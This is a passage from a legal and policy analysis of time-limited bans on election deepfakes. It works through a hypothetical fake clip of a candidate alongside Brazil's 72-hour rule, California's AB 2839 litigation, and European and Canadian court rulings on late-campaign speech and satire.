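The amendments contain no definition of "new", though the effect of the ban depends on it. Suppose Reyes is standing in Brazil and the satirist's clip exists before the ban begins. There are at least three ways to read the word:

| "New" means | Posted in July, reposted on the last Friday | Made in July, first posted on the last Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Made during the ban | Allowed | Allowed |
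| First published during the ban | Allowed | Banned |
| New to the account that posts it | Banned | Banned |

The middle reading seems the most natural. Brazil's 1997 general elections law makes it a crime to publish new campaign content online on polling day but lets earlier content stay up, so "new" there means previously unpublished. This reading also gives the ban on reposts a sensible purpose, which is to stop people sharing a fake that first appeared on Friday. Platforms can apply this reading because they know when a file first appeared on their service, though they usually can't tell when someone made it.

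The middle reading is easy to exploit. A saboteur could post the clip in July on an account that nobody follows, then repost it on the eve of the vote and say that it is old. The trimmed copy is another problem, since everything in it comes from the July version, yet it deceives people who wouldn't have been fooled by that version. Elsewhere, for copies of content that a court has already ordered removed, the resolution uses the test of whether the copy is "identical or substantially equivalent". Someone writing a similar rule could borrow that test but treat a copy as new if an edit has removed a label or a punchline.

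It is also uncertain whom the ban binds. Richter reported that the new rules apply to candidates and parties, but paragraph 3-A has no such limit. Under Article 27, a court may restrict what voters post under their own names only if the post offends the honour or image of a candidate or party, or spreads claims the voter knows to be untrue. A satirist could use this to defend a labelled cartoon posted on the last Friday, but the defence would be much weaker for a realistic clip about closing hospitals.

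The second paragraph of Article 33 exempts a message from the rules on election propaganda if an individual sends it consensually, either in private or in a group with restricted membership. The six friends can therefore keep joking about Reyes until the polls close, and the cousin can still forward the trimmed copy at eleven at night, which was the most harmful of the four settings. The court had reason to accept this gap, since enforcing the ban in private chats would mean reading them. But a clip can reach a large part of the electorate through a chain of small, exempt groups, and the 72-hour rule will do little to prevent that.

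### The burden of proof

Proving that a clip is synthetic may take longer than the three days of the ban. Under article 9-I, a judge may shift the burden of proof if the complainant would find it excessively hard to prove that the content was manipulated, but must give reasons for doing so. The person responsible for the clip must then explain how and at which stages of production they used AI, and show that the information in it is true.

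This helps Reyes if all she has is her own knowledge that she never said it. It could also help a dishonest candidate suppress a real recording. Boselli and colleagues warn that campaigns could use the article against authentic material, because someone who filmed a politician on a phone may be unable to prove that AI wasn't involved. Many AI tools keep no record that others can check, detection software still makes many mistakes, and people who only reposted a clip may know nothing about how it was made. Boselli and colleagues want judges to use the power cautiously and give detailed reasons.

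Wrongly ordering a real video down is most dangerous just before the vote. If a judge does so on Friday while the video's owner looks for the original file, the owner may win on Tuesday, too late for the ruling to matter. Journalists and campaigns can reduce this risk by keeping camera originals and dated project files from the start. Companies that run AI generators could help by giving users a dated record of each clip, which would also provide evidence on whether it was "new".

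### The Bolsonaro avatar

A month before the first round of the presidential election, Brazil's electoral court had to decide what counts as a deepfake. *Brazil's electoral court defines deepfakes. And lets one go* (Ribeiro, 2026) reports that on 25 July an AI-generated avatar of former president Jair Bolsonaro, with a synthesized voice, addressed his party's convention and endorsed his son Flávio for president. Bolsonaro was under house arrest, serving a 27-year sentence for leading a coup attempt. An alliance of left-wing parties complained that this was early campaigning and broke the ban on deepfakes. The ban has applied since 2024 to fakes that help or harm a candidate, even if the person shown has agreed.

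On 1 September the judges voted 4 to 3 against punishing Flávio Bolsonaro. According to Terra's *TSE define critérios para deepfake em campanha* (2026), the majority held that the ban covers only election propaganda and that the convention took place before the campaign formally began. The three dissenters accepted that the video might be lawful inside the hall but thought it became unlawful when the party streamed it live on social media.

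The dispute was about timing, audience and distribution, and hardly about the content. Meio News' *TSE define condições para conteúdo de IA ser considerado deepfake* (2026) reports that, by the same margin, the court held that streaming a convention doesn't automatically turn an endorsement into early campaigning. Judges must consider the content, language, audience and context. This test is reasonable for a court with weeks to think, but a platform would struggle to apply it to thousands of clips in an evening.

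The court also set three conditions for an unlawful deepfake. The content must be synthetic, it must be realistic enough to confuse voters, and it must create or alter the image or voice of a person, who may be living, dead or fictional. The definition excludes stylized avatars, unrealistic drawings, caricatures and technical improvements to picture or sound. AP's *Brazil's electoral court sets new standards for AI deepfakes* (2026) reports a 5 to 2 vote on the definition. Meio News reports the same vote on the point that the ban covers only election propaganda. The reports may describe one vote on several points, since Terra names the same two judges, Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva and Floriano de Azevedo Marques, as disagreeing with the definition. Cueva thought realism was irrelevant if the purpose was to help or harm a candidate.

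In March, Boselli and colleagues asked what the 72-hour rule added, since the permanent ban on deepfakes already seemed to cover the same material. Given the September definition, a plausible answer is that the rule mostly adds a ban on material that is unlikely to deceive anyone. A realistic fake of Reyes in campaign material is unlawful throughout the campaign. An AI caricature of her is lawful with a label until the last 72 hours, when paragraph 3-A bans it if it is new, because that paragraph covers synthetic content in general, whether or not it is realistic. A company that wanted to protect voters while restricting less satire could copy Brazil's dates and apply the September definition within them.

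### Working out the dates for one election

A statute sets the legal minimum, so a company that wants a stricter period must choose its own start and end dates. The best starting point for choosing them is the moment when voters can no longer change their votes.

Suppose Reyes's election is on Sunday 8 November and the polls close at 21:00. If the clip takes six hours to spread and a correction takes 24, as assumed earlier, the dangerous period begins 30 hours before the close, at 15:00 on Saturday. But 24 hours is too optimistic for a weekend, when newsrooms and complaints teams are short of staff. Allowing three days for a correction moves the start to 15:00 on Thursday, 78 hours before the close, which is near Brazil's 72 hours.

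**Early and postal voting.** Some people vote long before Thursday. Minnesota therefore starts its main deepfake window when absentee voting opens instead of a fixed number of days before the election. The rule then applies for longer, but the added time brings less benefit. If 30% of voters return their ballots evenly over the last two weeks, about 2.7% of all voters will vote during any 30-hour period, compared with 70% on polling day. A clip that voters see just before they vote can therefore affect about 26 times as many people on the last day. This favours a narrow rule on fake withdrawals and false voting dates from the time ballots go out, and a broader rule for the final days. The case for the early rule is weaker in Sweden, where people who vote early can change their vote at the polling station on election day.

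**Run-offs.** A calendar needs a provisional entry for each possible run-off, because nobody knows until the first count whether there will be one, and in some places it follows a week later. Brazil's first ban ended on the afternoon of Monday 5 October, and a second began on Thursday 22 October, before the run-off on the 25th. Campaigns could publish new, labelled AI caricatures for the 17 days in between. Other restrictions also returned for the second round. Emerenciano (2026), in *Eleições 2026*, reported on Friday 23 October that campaigns could no longer pay to promote posts online, and that this was the last day for television advertising and debates.

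A long window before a snap election may begin before anyone knows there will be a vote. South Korea's Constitutional Court removed President Yoon Suk Yeol on 4 April 2025, and the election for his successor took place 60 days later, on 3 June. A 90-day window would have begun on 5 March, before the office was vacant. A company's rule should take effect on the window's normal start date or the day the authorities announce the election, whichever is later. It should leave earlier posts alone unless somebody promotes them again.

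**Time zones.** "Three days before" is ambiguous unless the rule specifies a time and time zone. In the United States, the clocks went back on Sunday 1 November 2026, two days before the midterms. Seventy-two hours before polls closed at 20:00 on Tuesday was therefore 21:00 on Saturday, not 20:00. Large countries can also have several deadlines. India's 2024 general election had seven phases over six weeks, and the silence period under section 126 is measured back from the close of polls in each area, so campaigning could be banned in one district while it continued in neighbouring ones. Storing each deadline as an exact moment, with the area it applies to, avoids most of these mistakes.

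**Voters abroad.** Polling stations in Brazil all use Brasília time, but those abroad use local time. Voting in Wellington starts when it is 16:00 on Saturday in Brasília, and voting in Los Angeles ends when it is 21:00 on Sunday there, four hours after the polls close in Brazil. At least 45 days before a federal election, American states must send ballots to overseas and military voters who have asked for them. A company could watch for fakes aimed at these voters, such as a false deadline for returning ballots from abroad, since it would make little sense to apply the strictest rule to everybody for 45 days for the sake of a small group.

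**Local elections.** If a state held three evenly spaced elections a year, 120-day windows would cover 360 days, so a rule that applied to every politician in the state would be almost permanent. Applying the window only to people on the ballot solves much of this problem. The stricter check then covers a fake of a town's mayor before that town votes, but not a fake of a senator who isn't standing. This requires someone to maintain lists of candidates, which are least reliable before nominations close.

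Brazil's extra 24 hours after the polls close cover fakes of candidates and public figures, such as an invented concession speech. They don't cover a fake of anonymous officials shredding ballots, which may be more dangerous that night. California's law applied for 60 days longer to deceptive content about election officials and voting equipment than to deceptive content about candidates. A fixed number of hours suits a country that counts electronically in an evening, but where counting takes weeks, it is better to end this part of the rule when the authorities certify the result.

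For Reyes's election, the calendar might look like this:

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| Monday 28 September | Nominations close, and the list of candidates is final |
| Saturday 17 October | Narrow rule on fake withdrawals and false voting dates begins, two days before postal ballots go out |
| Thursday 5 November, 15:00 | Stricter rule on realistic fakes of candidates begins |
| Sunday 8 November, 21:00 | Polls close; fakes about the count now need the most attention |
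| Monday 9 November, 21:00 | Stricter rule on candidates ends |
| Thursday 19 November, 15:00 | Stricter rule returns if there is a run-off on 22 November |
| Certification of the result | Rule on fakes about the count ends |

### When silence stops the victim from replying

The main objection to silence periods is that they also silence the victim and, in some countries, the press. A candidate who obeys the law can't campaign against a lie that someone else illegally publishes during the silence. The Slovak recording appeared during such a period.

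The size of the problem depends on how strict the silence is. In the example above, the dangerous period lasts 24 hours and ends six hours before the polls close. If nobody may publish a correction during a 48-hour silence, the correction has to reach voters before the silence begins, so the saboteur can release the clip up to 78 hours before the close and still escape a full reply. The dangerous period grows from 24 hours to 72. That is the worst case, because few silence laws stop all news reporting and a denial may not count as campaigning. But a cautious editor or campaign lawyer may still hold back a correction to avoid the risk of breaking the law.

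One answer is that the silence period also slows the spread of false claims. On the evening of Friday 5 May 2017, two days before the French presidential run-off, someone published a large collection of emails stolen from Emmanuel Macron's campaign. A few minutes before the silence began at midnight, the campaign issued a statement saying that there were forgeries among the real documents. The commission supervising the election campaign asked the media not to report the contents, and French newspapers largely held back. Macron could say no more, but the leak also got less coverage than it would have on a normal weekend. This protection is much weaker for a clip that spreads by private message, without press coverage.

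France also tries to prevent the situation from arising. Article L48-2 of its electoral code bars candidates from raising a new point of controversy so late that opponents cannot usefully reply before the campaign ends. The principle is good because it restricts late surprises without restricting replies. But it binds only candidates, so it does not stop other people from raising such points through anonymous accounts.

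A ban limited to synthetic content, like Brazil's 72-hour rule, is better because Reyes can still film a real denial on her phone and post it on Friday night. But other Brazilian rules bar her campaign from paying to promote the denial in the last 48 hours and from publishing new campaign content online on polling day. Paragraph 3-A also has no express exception for a newspaper that shows the fake to debunk it. The paper could argue that a news report isn't election propaganda, but it would be safer to describe the clip. Printing a single frame with "false" across it would also be safer, though even that might count as republication.

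A new rule can avoid these problems by explicitly exempting replies. The exemption should cover the person the fake depicts, news reports that identify it as fake, and the election authority. It should also let the victim pay to send the denial to people who may have seen the clip. A candidate could abuse this by using a "denial" of an obscure fake as a last advertisement, but would gain little if the reply were limited to the false claim and to roughly the audience the fake reached. The election authority can speak confidently about polling dates and withdrawals because it keeps those records. It will be more reluctant to declare what Reyes did or didn't say about hospitals, so replies to that kind of fake have to come from her and from journalists.

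## What courts have let timed rules forbid

The leading American case on election-day speech arose in Alabama, where state law made it a crime to solicit votes on the day of an election. In 1962, James Mills, editor of the *Birmingham Post-Herald*, published an editorial on the day of a city referendum urging readers to replace the city's commissioners with a mayor and council. The state prosecuted him.

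Alabama's highest court upheld the state's ban on election-day campaigning, reasoning that it protected voters from last-minute charges that nobody had time to answer. In *Mills v. Alabama* (1966), the US Supreme Court pointed out that the ban did the opposite. People could make accusations until midnight before election day, and it was then a crime to answer them on election day, the only time an answer could still be effective.

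The Supreme Court has upheld a limit on speech tied to polling day, but the limit applied only near polling places. Tennessee banned campaigning within 100 feet of the entrance to a polling place and allowed it beyond that distance. Mary Rebecca Freeman, the treasurer of a city council campaign, sued. In *Burson v. Freeman* (1992), the court upheld the ban by 5 to 3. Four of the five justices in the majority applied strict scrutiny, the test for most laws that restrict speech because of its content. Under that test, the government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. The four justices relied on the long history of bribery and intimidation at the polls, and on the fact that all 50 states had some kind of restricted zone.

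A state normally needs evidence that a restriction has to be as broad as it is. The four judges relaxed that requirement for Tennessee because campaigners at the door of a polling place can physically interfere with people trying to vote. A clip on a phone can't physically interfere with voters, so a state that wanted to ban the Reyes clip would have to produce the evidence.

*FEC v. Wisconsin Right to Life* (2007) concerned a federal law that, for 30 days before a primary and 60 days before a general election, barred corporations and unions from paying for broadcast advertisements that named a federal candidate. In August 2004, an anti-abortion group wanted to keep running advertisements that asked people to tell Wisconsin's two senators to stop blocking votes on judges. One of them, Russ Feingold, was up for re-election. The court ruled for the group by 5 to 4. Chief Justice Roberts wrote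 that the government could apply the ban only to an advertisement that could reasonably be read only as an appeal to vote for or against a candidate. He refused to treat the date as evidence of such an appeal, because every advertisement under the ban ran shortly before an election. In *Citizens United* (2010), the court struck down the funding ban altogether.

### California's 120-day window

California's AB 2839 seemed to have a better chance than these laws because it covered only deceptive media. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024) describes the video that led to the law. On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts political humour as "Mr. Reagan", released "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY". It put an AI imitation of Harris's voice over her own campaign advertisement and had her call herself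 "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk shared the video the same day, and his post got more than 100 million views. Two days later Governor Gavin Newsom wrote that manipulating a voice like this should be illegal, and on 17 September he signed AB 2839. Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute say on their page *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) that they sued within minutes.

The law banned people from knowingly and with malice distributing election communications with "materially deceptive" content, meaning digitally made or altered media that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record. The ban covered fakes of candidates that were reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, and fakes of election officials, elected officials or voting equipment that were likely to undermine confidence in the result.

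The ban applied for 120 days before any election in California and for 60 days afterwards. The 60 days did not apply to fakes of candidates. In 2026 California had a primary on 2 June and a general election on 3 November, so the ban on fakes of candidates would have applied for about eight months of the year. For fakes of election officials, the two periods would have overlapped, so the ban would have run without a break from 2 February 2026 to 2 January 2027.

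Candidates, election officials and anyone who received the content could ask a court for an order to stop it. Recipients could also claim damages, even from someone who had only republished it. A video with 100 million views would have an enormous number of potential plaintiffs, and a rival campaign could sue a satirist to occupy their lawyers in the final week before the election.

Judge John Mendez suspended nearly all of the law on 2 October 2024, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". He accepted that protecting elections was a compelling interest but thought that replies and existing laws on defamation, privacy and copyright were ways to do it that restricted less speech. He quoted Justice Brandeis, who wrote in *Whitney v. California* (1927) that the remedy for falsehood is more speech "if there be time" to expose it.

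That condition is the best argument for a timed rule, but the case hardly tested it. Kohls posted his video 102 days before the election, and the governor of California replied within two days. So Judge Mendez did not have to consider what remedy there would be for a convincing fake that appears at ten o'clock on the evening before the election.

### The final judgment

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California made the result permanent in its *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (29 August 2025). By then the satirical website The Babylon Bee and the humorist Kelly Chang Rickert had joined the case. Judge Mendez found that AB 2839 discriminated by viewpoint as well as by subject, because it banned fakes that hurt a candidate and allowed fakes that helped. The law would have allowed an AI video of Reyes carrying a child out of a burning hospital, however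 many people it deceived. Brazil's permanent ban on deepfakes would avoid this particular objection because it applies whether they help or harm a candidate.

California compared its law to constitutional laws on defamation and fraud. Judge Mendez replied that those laws generally require actual harm and let only the injured person sue, whereas AB 2839 required only that harm be "reasonably likely" and let almost anyone sue. AB 2839 also covered content that defamation law might not, such as the Reyes clip. Closing every hospital is an unpopular policy but not obviously a disgraceful one, so Reyes might well fail in a defamation case even if the clip made her lose the election.

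He also found the law too vague, because whether a fake harms a candidate's prospects depends on who watches it. He gave the example of an AI video of a candidate calling for open borders, which might attract some voters and repel others. California also had trouble applying its own test. Early in the case it told the court that a voter could have taken the Harris video for real. Later it argued that the plaintiffs' parodies did not purport to be authentic, and at the hearing its lawyer took no position on whether the Harris video broke the law.

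The judgment suggests several narrower laws that might survive. California could restrict its ban to checkable falsehoods about the time, date, place or manner of voting, or to falsehoods that actually interfere with voting or intimidate voters. It could also limit the right to sue to candidates harmed by a fake. The Supreme Court had already taken a similar view in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), when it struck down a ban on political clothing at polling places but added that states may prohibit "messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures". Such falsehoods also gain the most from being released late, so the rule most likely to survive in court is close to the one that would prevent the most harm.

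The weakest part of the judgment is its reliance on corrections. California's expert said that deepfakes spread too fast and leave too strong an impression for governments to counteract them. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to Community Notes, the notes that users add to posts on X, and to X's chatbot Grok as solutions already in use. Judge Mendez ruled for the plaintiffs on this point because the state had to prove that milder measures would fail and had not done so. A state defending a one-week rule could try to meet that burden with evidence on how long corrections take. But a shorter window would not have saved AB 2839, because neither ruling depended on the number of days, and the law would still have favoured flattering fakes and left people guessing what counted as harm.

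### What the satire label would have done

AB 2839 exempted satire only if it carried a label stating that the content "has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody". In a video, the label had to stay on screen throughout, in type at least as large as any other text. A label that size would have filled the whole frame of Kohls's video. Judge Mendez wrote in 2025 that a mandatory disclaimer would "kill the joke".

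Kohls did not object to telling people that the video was a parody, since he had put the word in its title. But a title is easily lost, as it was in Musk's post, and most of those 100 million views came without that warning. The strongest argument for requiring a label inside the picture is that it would have stayed with the video. Small text in the corner would have stayed too, although someone could crop it out.

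The two rulings differ on whether a smaller label would be lawful. In 2024 Judge Mendez wrote that labelling requirements could be constitutional if they were narrow enough, and he left in force a requirement that audio carry a spoken notice at the beginning and end and every two minutes in between. In 2025 he struck that down too, because it applied only to candidates who made fakes of themselves. He also refused to save the satire label by removing its size requirement, because with the ban gone, satirists would have had to label their work while people who meant to deceive would not. A modest label on all realistic AI election media, satirical or not, would avoid that problem but would still have to pass strict scrutiny.

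### Appeals, Hawaii and Minnesota

California did not appeal the ruling on AB 2839, according to Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026). However, the final order protects only the three named plaintiffs from enforcement of the law, whereas the 2024 order had no such limit. Between the two orders, the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. CASA* that federal judges generally may not protect people outside the case. Another satirist could cite the AB 2839 judgment but would have to persuade a new judge to follow it.

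The pending appeal concerns a companion law, AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content after users reported it. Judge Mendez blocked it under Section 230, a federal law that prevents courts from treating platforms as the publishers of what their users post. Lawyers for Rumble, a video platform, also argue that AB 2655 violates the First Amendment. They say Rumble's reviewers would have to work out what at least 866 candidates had and hadn't said. MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reports that in January 2026 California asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to reinstate the law. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

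AB 2655 gave platforms 36 hours to answer a report. Under the earlier assumptions about the Reyes clip, the dangerous period starts 30 hours before the polls close. A platform that received her complaint at the start of that period could reply six hours after the polls closed and still meet the deadline. The law would have imposed months of work on platforms without guaranteeing a decision before voting ended.

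Judge Shanlyn Park permanently blocked Hawaii's law on 30 January 2026, three days before it was due to apply to that year's elections. The law covered the period from the first working day of February in every even-numbered year until the general election, about nine months. It banned distributing "materially deceptive media" in reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate or changing how people vote (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*, 2026). Recklessness is easier to prove than the knowing deception required by California's law. Hawaii's law also carried criminal penalties (Calvert, *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, 2026). Park objected that it required no actual harm and left the question of risk to the "value judgments and biases of the enforcement agency" (Fox News).

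Minnesota has so far kept its law. Kohls and a state legislator, Mary Franson, challenged it in September 2024, but a federal judge refused to suspend it in January 2025. The judge found that Kohls faced no real threat of prosecution, because he labels his videos as parody and the law covers only fakes that a reasonable person would believe. She also found that Franson, who sued after 16 months, had waited too long to get an emergency order. An appeals court upheld the refusal later that year. Neither court decided whether the law was constitutional. X Corp. raised that question in a separate lawsuit in April 2025.

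### Courts that accept more

American judges tend to protect speech more strongly as a vote approaches. In 2015 Massachusetts's highest court called it "remarkable" to suggest that an election gives the government more power to restrict speech, in a ruling that Alliance Defending Freedom cites. The European Court of Human Rights, by contrast, said in *Bowman v. the United Kingdom* (1998) that states may sometimes need limits before an election "of a type which would not usually be acceptable", because they must protect free elections as well as free speech. But it found that Britain had gone too far by making it a crime for private citizens to spend more than £5 on leaflets about candidates.

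The Strasbourg court applied this approach to false statements in *Brzeziński v. Poland* (2019). During the 2006 local elections, the candidate Zenon Brzeziński distributed a booklet criticizing how local politicians ran the municipality. Polish law gave judges 24 hours to decide complaints about untrue campaign material, with another 24 for an appeal. The Polish judges ordered him to stop distributing the booklet, correct it, apologize in the press and pay money to a charity.

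The European judges accepted that a state may use fast proceedings against false claims about candidates, but they ruled that Poland had violated Brzeziński's freedom of expression. The Polish courts had called his statements lies almost at once, expected him to prove them true and barely considered whether some were opinions with a factual basis. A court that must rule within 24 hours is more likely to be fair to both sides on a simple question, such as whether Reyes has withdrawn, than on her record on hospitals.

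An earlier case more closely resembles a deepfake released late in a campaign. Just before Ukraine's 1999 presidential election, Sergey Salov gave out copies of a forged newspaper reporting that President Leonid Kuchma had died. A Ukrainian court gave him a suspended prison sentence for interfering with the vote. In *Salov v. Ukraine* (2005), the Strasbourg court found the conviction disproportionate. Salov hadn't written the article, had doubts about it and had given out only a handful of copies. The cousin who forwards the Reyes clip could make a similar defence, so a law with criminal penalties is safer if it targets whoever made the fake or knowingly launched it.

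France's 2018 law, which lets a judge order platforms to stop false claims within 48 hours, survived because the Constitutional Council read it narrowly. In December 2018 the council held that a judge may act only if both the falsity of the claim and the threat to the vote are obvious. It excluded opinions, parodies, partial inaccuracies and exaggerations. The first attempt to use the law failed. Two politicians complained in May 2019 about a tweet in which the interior minister said protesters had attacked a Paris hospital. The judge found that the tweet exaggerated real events and that nobody had shown artificial or automated distribution. The press had also disputed the tweet immediately, so voters could make up their own minds. The forwarded Reyes clip would meet the falsity requirement, but the law probably wouldn't cover it because family members were sharing it by hand.

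In *Thomson Newspapers* (1998), Canada's Supreme Court struck down, by 5 to 3, a federal ban on publishing new opinion polls from the Friday midnight before a Monday election until voting ended. The government argued that a misleading poll might appear too late for anyone to check it. The court accepted this as a serious aim but objected that the ban covered accurate polls as well as bad ones. Publishers could have disclosed their methods instead, so readers could judge a poll for themselves. Parliament later required that disclosure and kept a shorter ban, on polling day only. In *Harper v. Canada* (2004), the court upheld a polling-day ban on election advertising, the sort of limit that had failed in Alabama. But the Canadian ban exempted news, editorials and individuals' unpaid political posts online, so people could still answer a late accusation.

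### Length, falsity and the chance to reply

| Rule | When it applied | Limited to falsehoods? | Whom it bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama, electioneering | Election day | No | Everyone, including newspapers | Fell |
| Tennessee, polling-place zone | Election day | No | Everyone within 100 feet | Survived |
| United States, broadcast advertisements | 30 or 60 days before | No | Corporations and unions | Fell |
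| California, AB 2839 | 120 days before, up to 60 after | Yes, knowing ones | Nearly everyone, with lighter rules for some | Fell |
| France, 2018 law | About three months before | Yes, obvious and deliberate ones | Websites and platforms | Survived, with conditions |
| Canada, opinion polls | Nearly three days before | No | Everyone | Fell |
| Canada, election advertising | Polling day | No | Advertisers, not the press | Survived |

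A short period does not save a rule that covers too much. Alabama's ban lasted one day and was struck down, while the French law applies for months and survived because it covers so little. The length of the period matters more to how convincing the state's justification is. A state can plausibly argue that nobody has time to answer a fake released on the last Saturday before an election, but that argument is not plausible for a fake released in July.

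In the United States, a rule that forbids only false statements can still be struck down, because even a deliberate lie can be protected speech. A rule that also covers true statements is much harder to defend. Courts elsewhere also consider what the speaker knew. In 2021 an Ontario judge struck down a Canadian ban on certain false statements about candidates because Parliament had removed the word "knowingly", so an honest mistake could be an offence. Parliament then restored the requirement that the speaker know the statement is false.

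Judges have been most sympathetic to timed rules that leave room for a reply, and the legally safest rule for an American state would build on this. In the last week before an election, it could ban people from knowingly distributing realistic fakes about when, where or how to vote. It could let only the election authority or an affected candidate sue, and exempt corrections and news reports. Fake announcements that a candidate has withdrawn are a slightly harder case because they concern a candidate as well as the vote, but an official record can disprove them just as quickly. The hospital clip would remain lawful under this rule. A state that tried to ban it too would face most of the objections that defeated AB 2839.

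### What companies may do

These limits bind governments. A private company may refuse to make or host the Reyes clip at any time, including 120 days before the vote, unless a law forbids the refusal. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform's choices about which posts to show in a feed and in what order can be protected speech. Section 230 provides a further defence. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Meta In Publisher's Appeal Over Account Ban* reports that the Ninth Circuit used it to shield Meta after it cancelled a Canadian news site's Facebook account. Neither case involved an AI generator, which makes the clip instead of arranging other people's posts, but a company that refuses a request is restricting only what its own tool produces.

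Some laws limit this freedom. A Florida law passed in 2021 would stop large platforms from pushing posts by or about a candidate down the feed between the day the candidate qualifies and election day. A platform that restricted fakes of Reyes during that period could then break the law. A judge blocked the law that year, and *Judge Says Florida’s Social Media Law Is “Literally Impossible” To Obey* (Masnick, 2026) reports that the same judge has now declined to decide the case for either side without a trial. American broadcasters have had less choice for decades, because federal law forbids them to censor a candidate's own advertisements, even if one contains a deepfake of a rival. In the European Union, platforms must set out their restrictions in their terms, apply them proportionately and give reasons to users whose posts they restrict, so they must publish a rule for the last week before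 an election before that week begins.

In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the government may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech that the government itself could not lawfully suppress. An election office may tell a platform that a video gives the wrong polling date, but threatening to punish the platform for leaving the video up could violate the First Amendment.

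A company could lawfully copy AB 2839 into its own terms of service, but it would then have the same problem as California's lawyer at the hearing. Its reviewers would have to decide whether clips like the Harris video were "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's prospects, perhaps within minutes and thousands of times a day. They could more often tell whether a clip is realistic, whether the candidate really said the words and whether it concerns the voting process, so a rule based on those questions would be easier to apply.

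## Deciding what counts as satire

Laws that exempt satire differ in what a reviewer has to establish: the maker's purpose, what a reasonable viewer would believe, or whether the clip carries a label. For the Reyes clip, some of these tests give the same result for the satirist's post and the trimmed copy on the cousin's phone.

### Purpose, belief or label

Texas's 2019 law covers only videos "created with the intent to deceive", so it doesn't apply to a satirist who made the Reyes clip as a joke. It may not apply to the trimmed copy either, since a satirist made everything in it. A prosecutor would have to argue that cutting the last line created a new video. Intent is also hard to prove, and a saboteur can always claim the video was a joke.

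California's 2019 deepfake law and New York's 2024 law exempt material that "constitutes satire or parody" but define neither word, so a reviewer has to choose a test. California's AB 2839 added a requirement for an on-screen label, which is easy to check, but someone trying to deceive viewers can add the label too. Minnesota's law has no separate exemption for satire. It covers only fakes that a reasonable person would believe, so it protects obvious parody but not necessarily convincing parody.

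The best-known American ruling on parody, *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), also depended on what readers would believe. In November 1983 *Hustler* magazine printed a mock Campari advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described his "first time", a drunken encounter with his mother in an outhouse. The magazine told readers in small print not to take the advertisement seriously, and listed it as fiction on the contents page. A jury rejected Falwell's libel claim because nobody could reasonably read the parody as fact, but awarded him damages for emotional distress.

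The US Supreme Court overturned the award without dissent. It held that a public figure cannot win such damages over a parody unless the parody contains a false statement of fact and the publisher knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The publisher's ill will does not change this. The court also refused to let jurors punish speech for being outrageous, because they might punish views they disliked.

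The knowledge requirement may not help the satirist much, because he or she knows that Reyes never made the announcement. A case would probably depend on whether viewers could reasonably take the clip as fact. People who receive the trimmed copy could, unlike followers who hear the last line. *Hustler* faced less risk, since a reader who missed both disclaimers would still have found the story absurd.

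Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act combines purpose, belief and a label. It requires people who use AI professionally to disclose that a deepfake is artificial, and DLA Piper (2026) confirms that this duty took effect on 2 August 2026 without deferral. If the deepfake is part of an "evidently" satirical work, the maker must still disclose it but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The six friends don't have this duty because they aren't acting professionally.

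In guidelines of 20 July, the European Commission (2026) defines satire as content meant to criticize society, business, politics or public figures through humour. The satire must also be evident to the people who see it. The lighter rule doesn't cover ambiguous clips, and if a clip mixes information and jokes, the maker must label it in the ordinary way. The Commission requires makers to consider everyone likely to see the clip, including children and older people, rather than an "average" viewer. They don't have to consider people who see it only because third parties spread it beyond its foreseeable audience.

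| Rule | What the reviewer decides | Satirist's post | Trimmed copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Did the maker intend to deceive? | Lawful | Unclear |
| Minnesota | Would a reasonable person believe it? | Probably lawful | May be unlawful |
| California, AB 2839 (struck down) | Is it satire with the full label on screen? | Not exempt | Not exempt |
| *Hustler v. Falwell* | Could people reasonably take it as fact? | Probably protected | Less protected |
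| EU, article 50(4) | Is the satire evident to those who see it? | Label required, lighter if evident | Maker not responsible for unforeseeable spread |

### Criticism and checkable claims

Brazil's electoral court has offered another way to decide what counts as satire, based on the kind of claim a message makes. On 13 June 2026 Lindbergh Farias, a congressman allied with President Lula, posted a video on Instagram of a football match in which Lula's side beat Flávio Bolsonaro's. The caption linked the Bolsonaros to militias. The video had about 30,600 views by the time Bolsonaro's party complained. The Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's *Referendo na Medida Liminar na Representação Nº 0601093-32.2026.6.00.0000* (2026) records that on 14 August the judges unanimously confirmed an interim order to remove the post within 24 hours.

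Farias lost because the video had no AI label. The judge in charge of the case, André Mendonça, accepted that satire, exaggeration and sporting metaphors are a normal part of politics. But he thought a playful tone did not remove the risk of confusion, since people often watch short videos without context or much attention.

Mendonça also distinguished criticism from factual accusations, although the order did not depend on this distinction. How harsh a statement is does not affect which category it falls into. Saying that a candidate tolerates organized crime can be criticism, because it expresses a judgement about alliances and choices. Saying that the candidate took a gang's money or met its members is an accusation of specific, verifiable conduct, so it needs at least some basis in fact.

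By this test, "Reyes would let the hospitals rot" is criticism, and "Reyes has signed an order to close them" is a factual accusation. Nobody can verify the clip's promise about the future yet, but anyone can check whether Reyes made the announcement. A realistic fake of someone speaking nearly always implies at least that the person said those words. Another judge, Floriano de Azevedo Marques, was much stricter, writing that fabricating someone's speech for an electoral purpose is unlawful even if it deceives nobody and flatters the person shown. That would rule out almost all AI impersonation in campaign satire. The definition the court adopted in September is better for satirists because it covers only content realistic enough to confuse voters.

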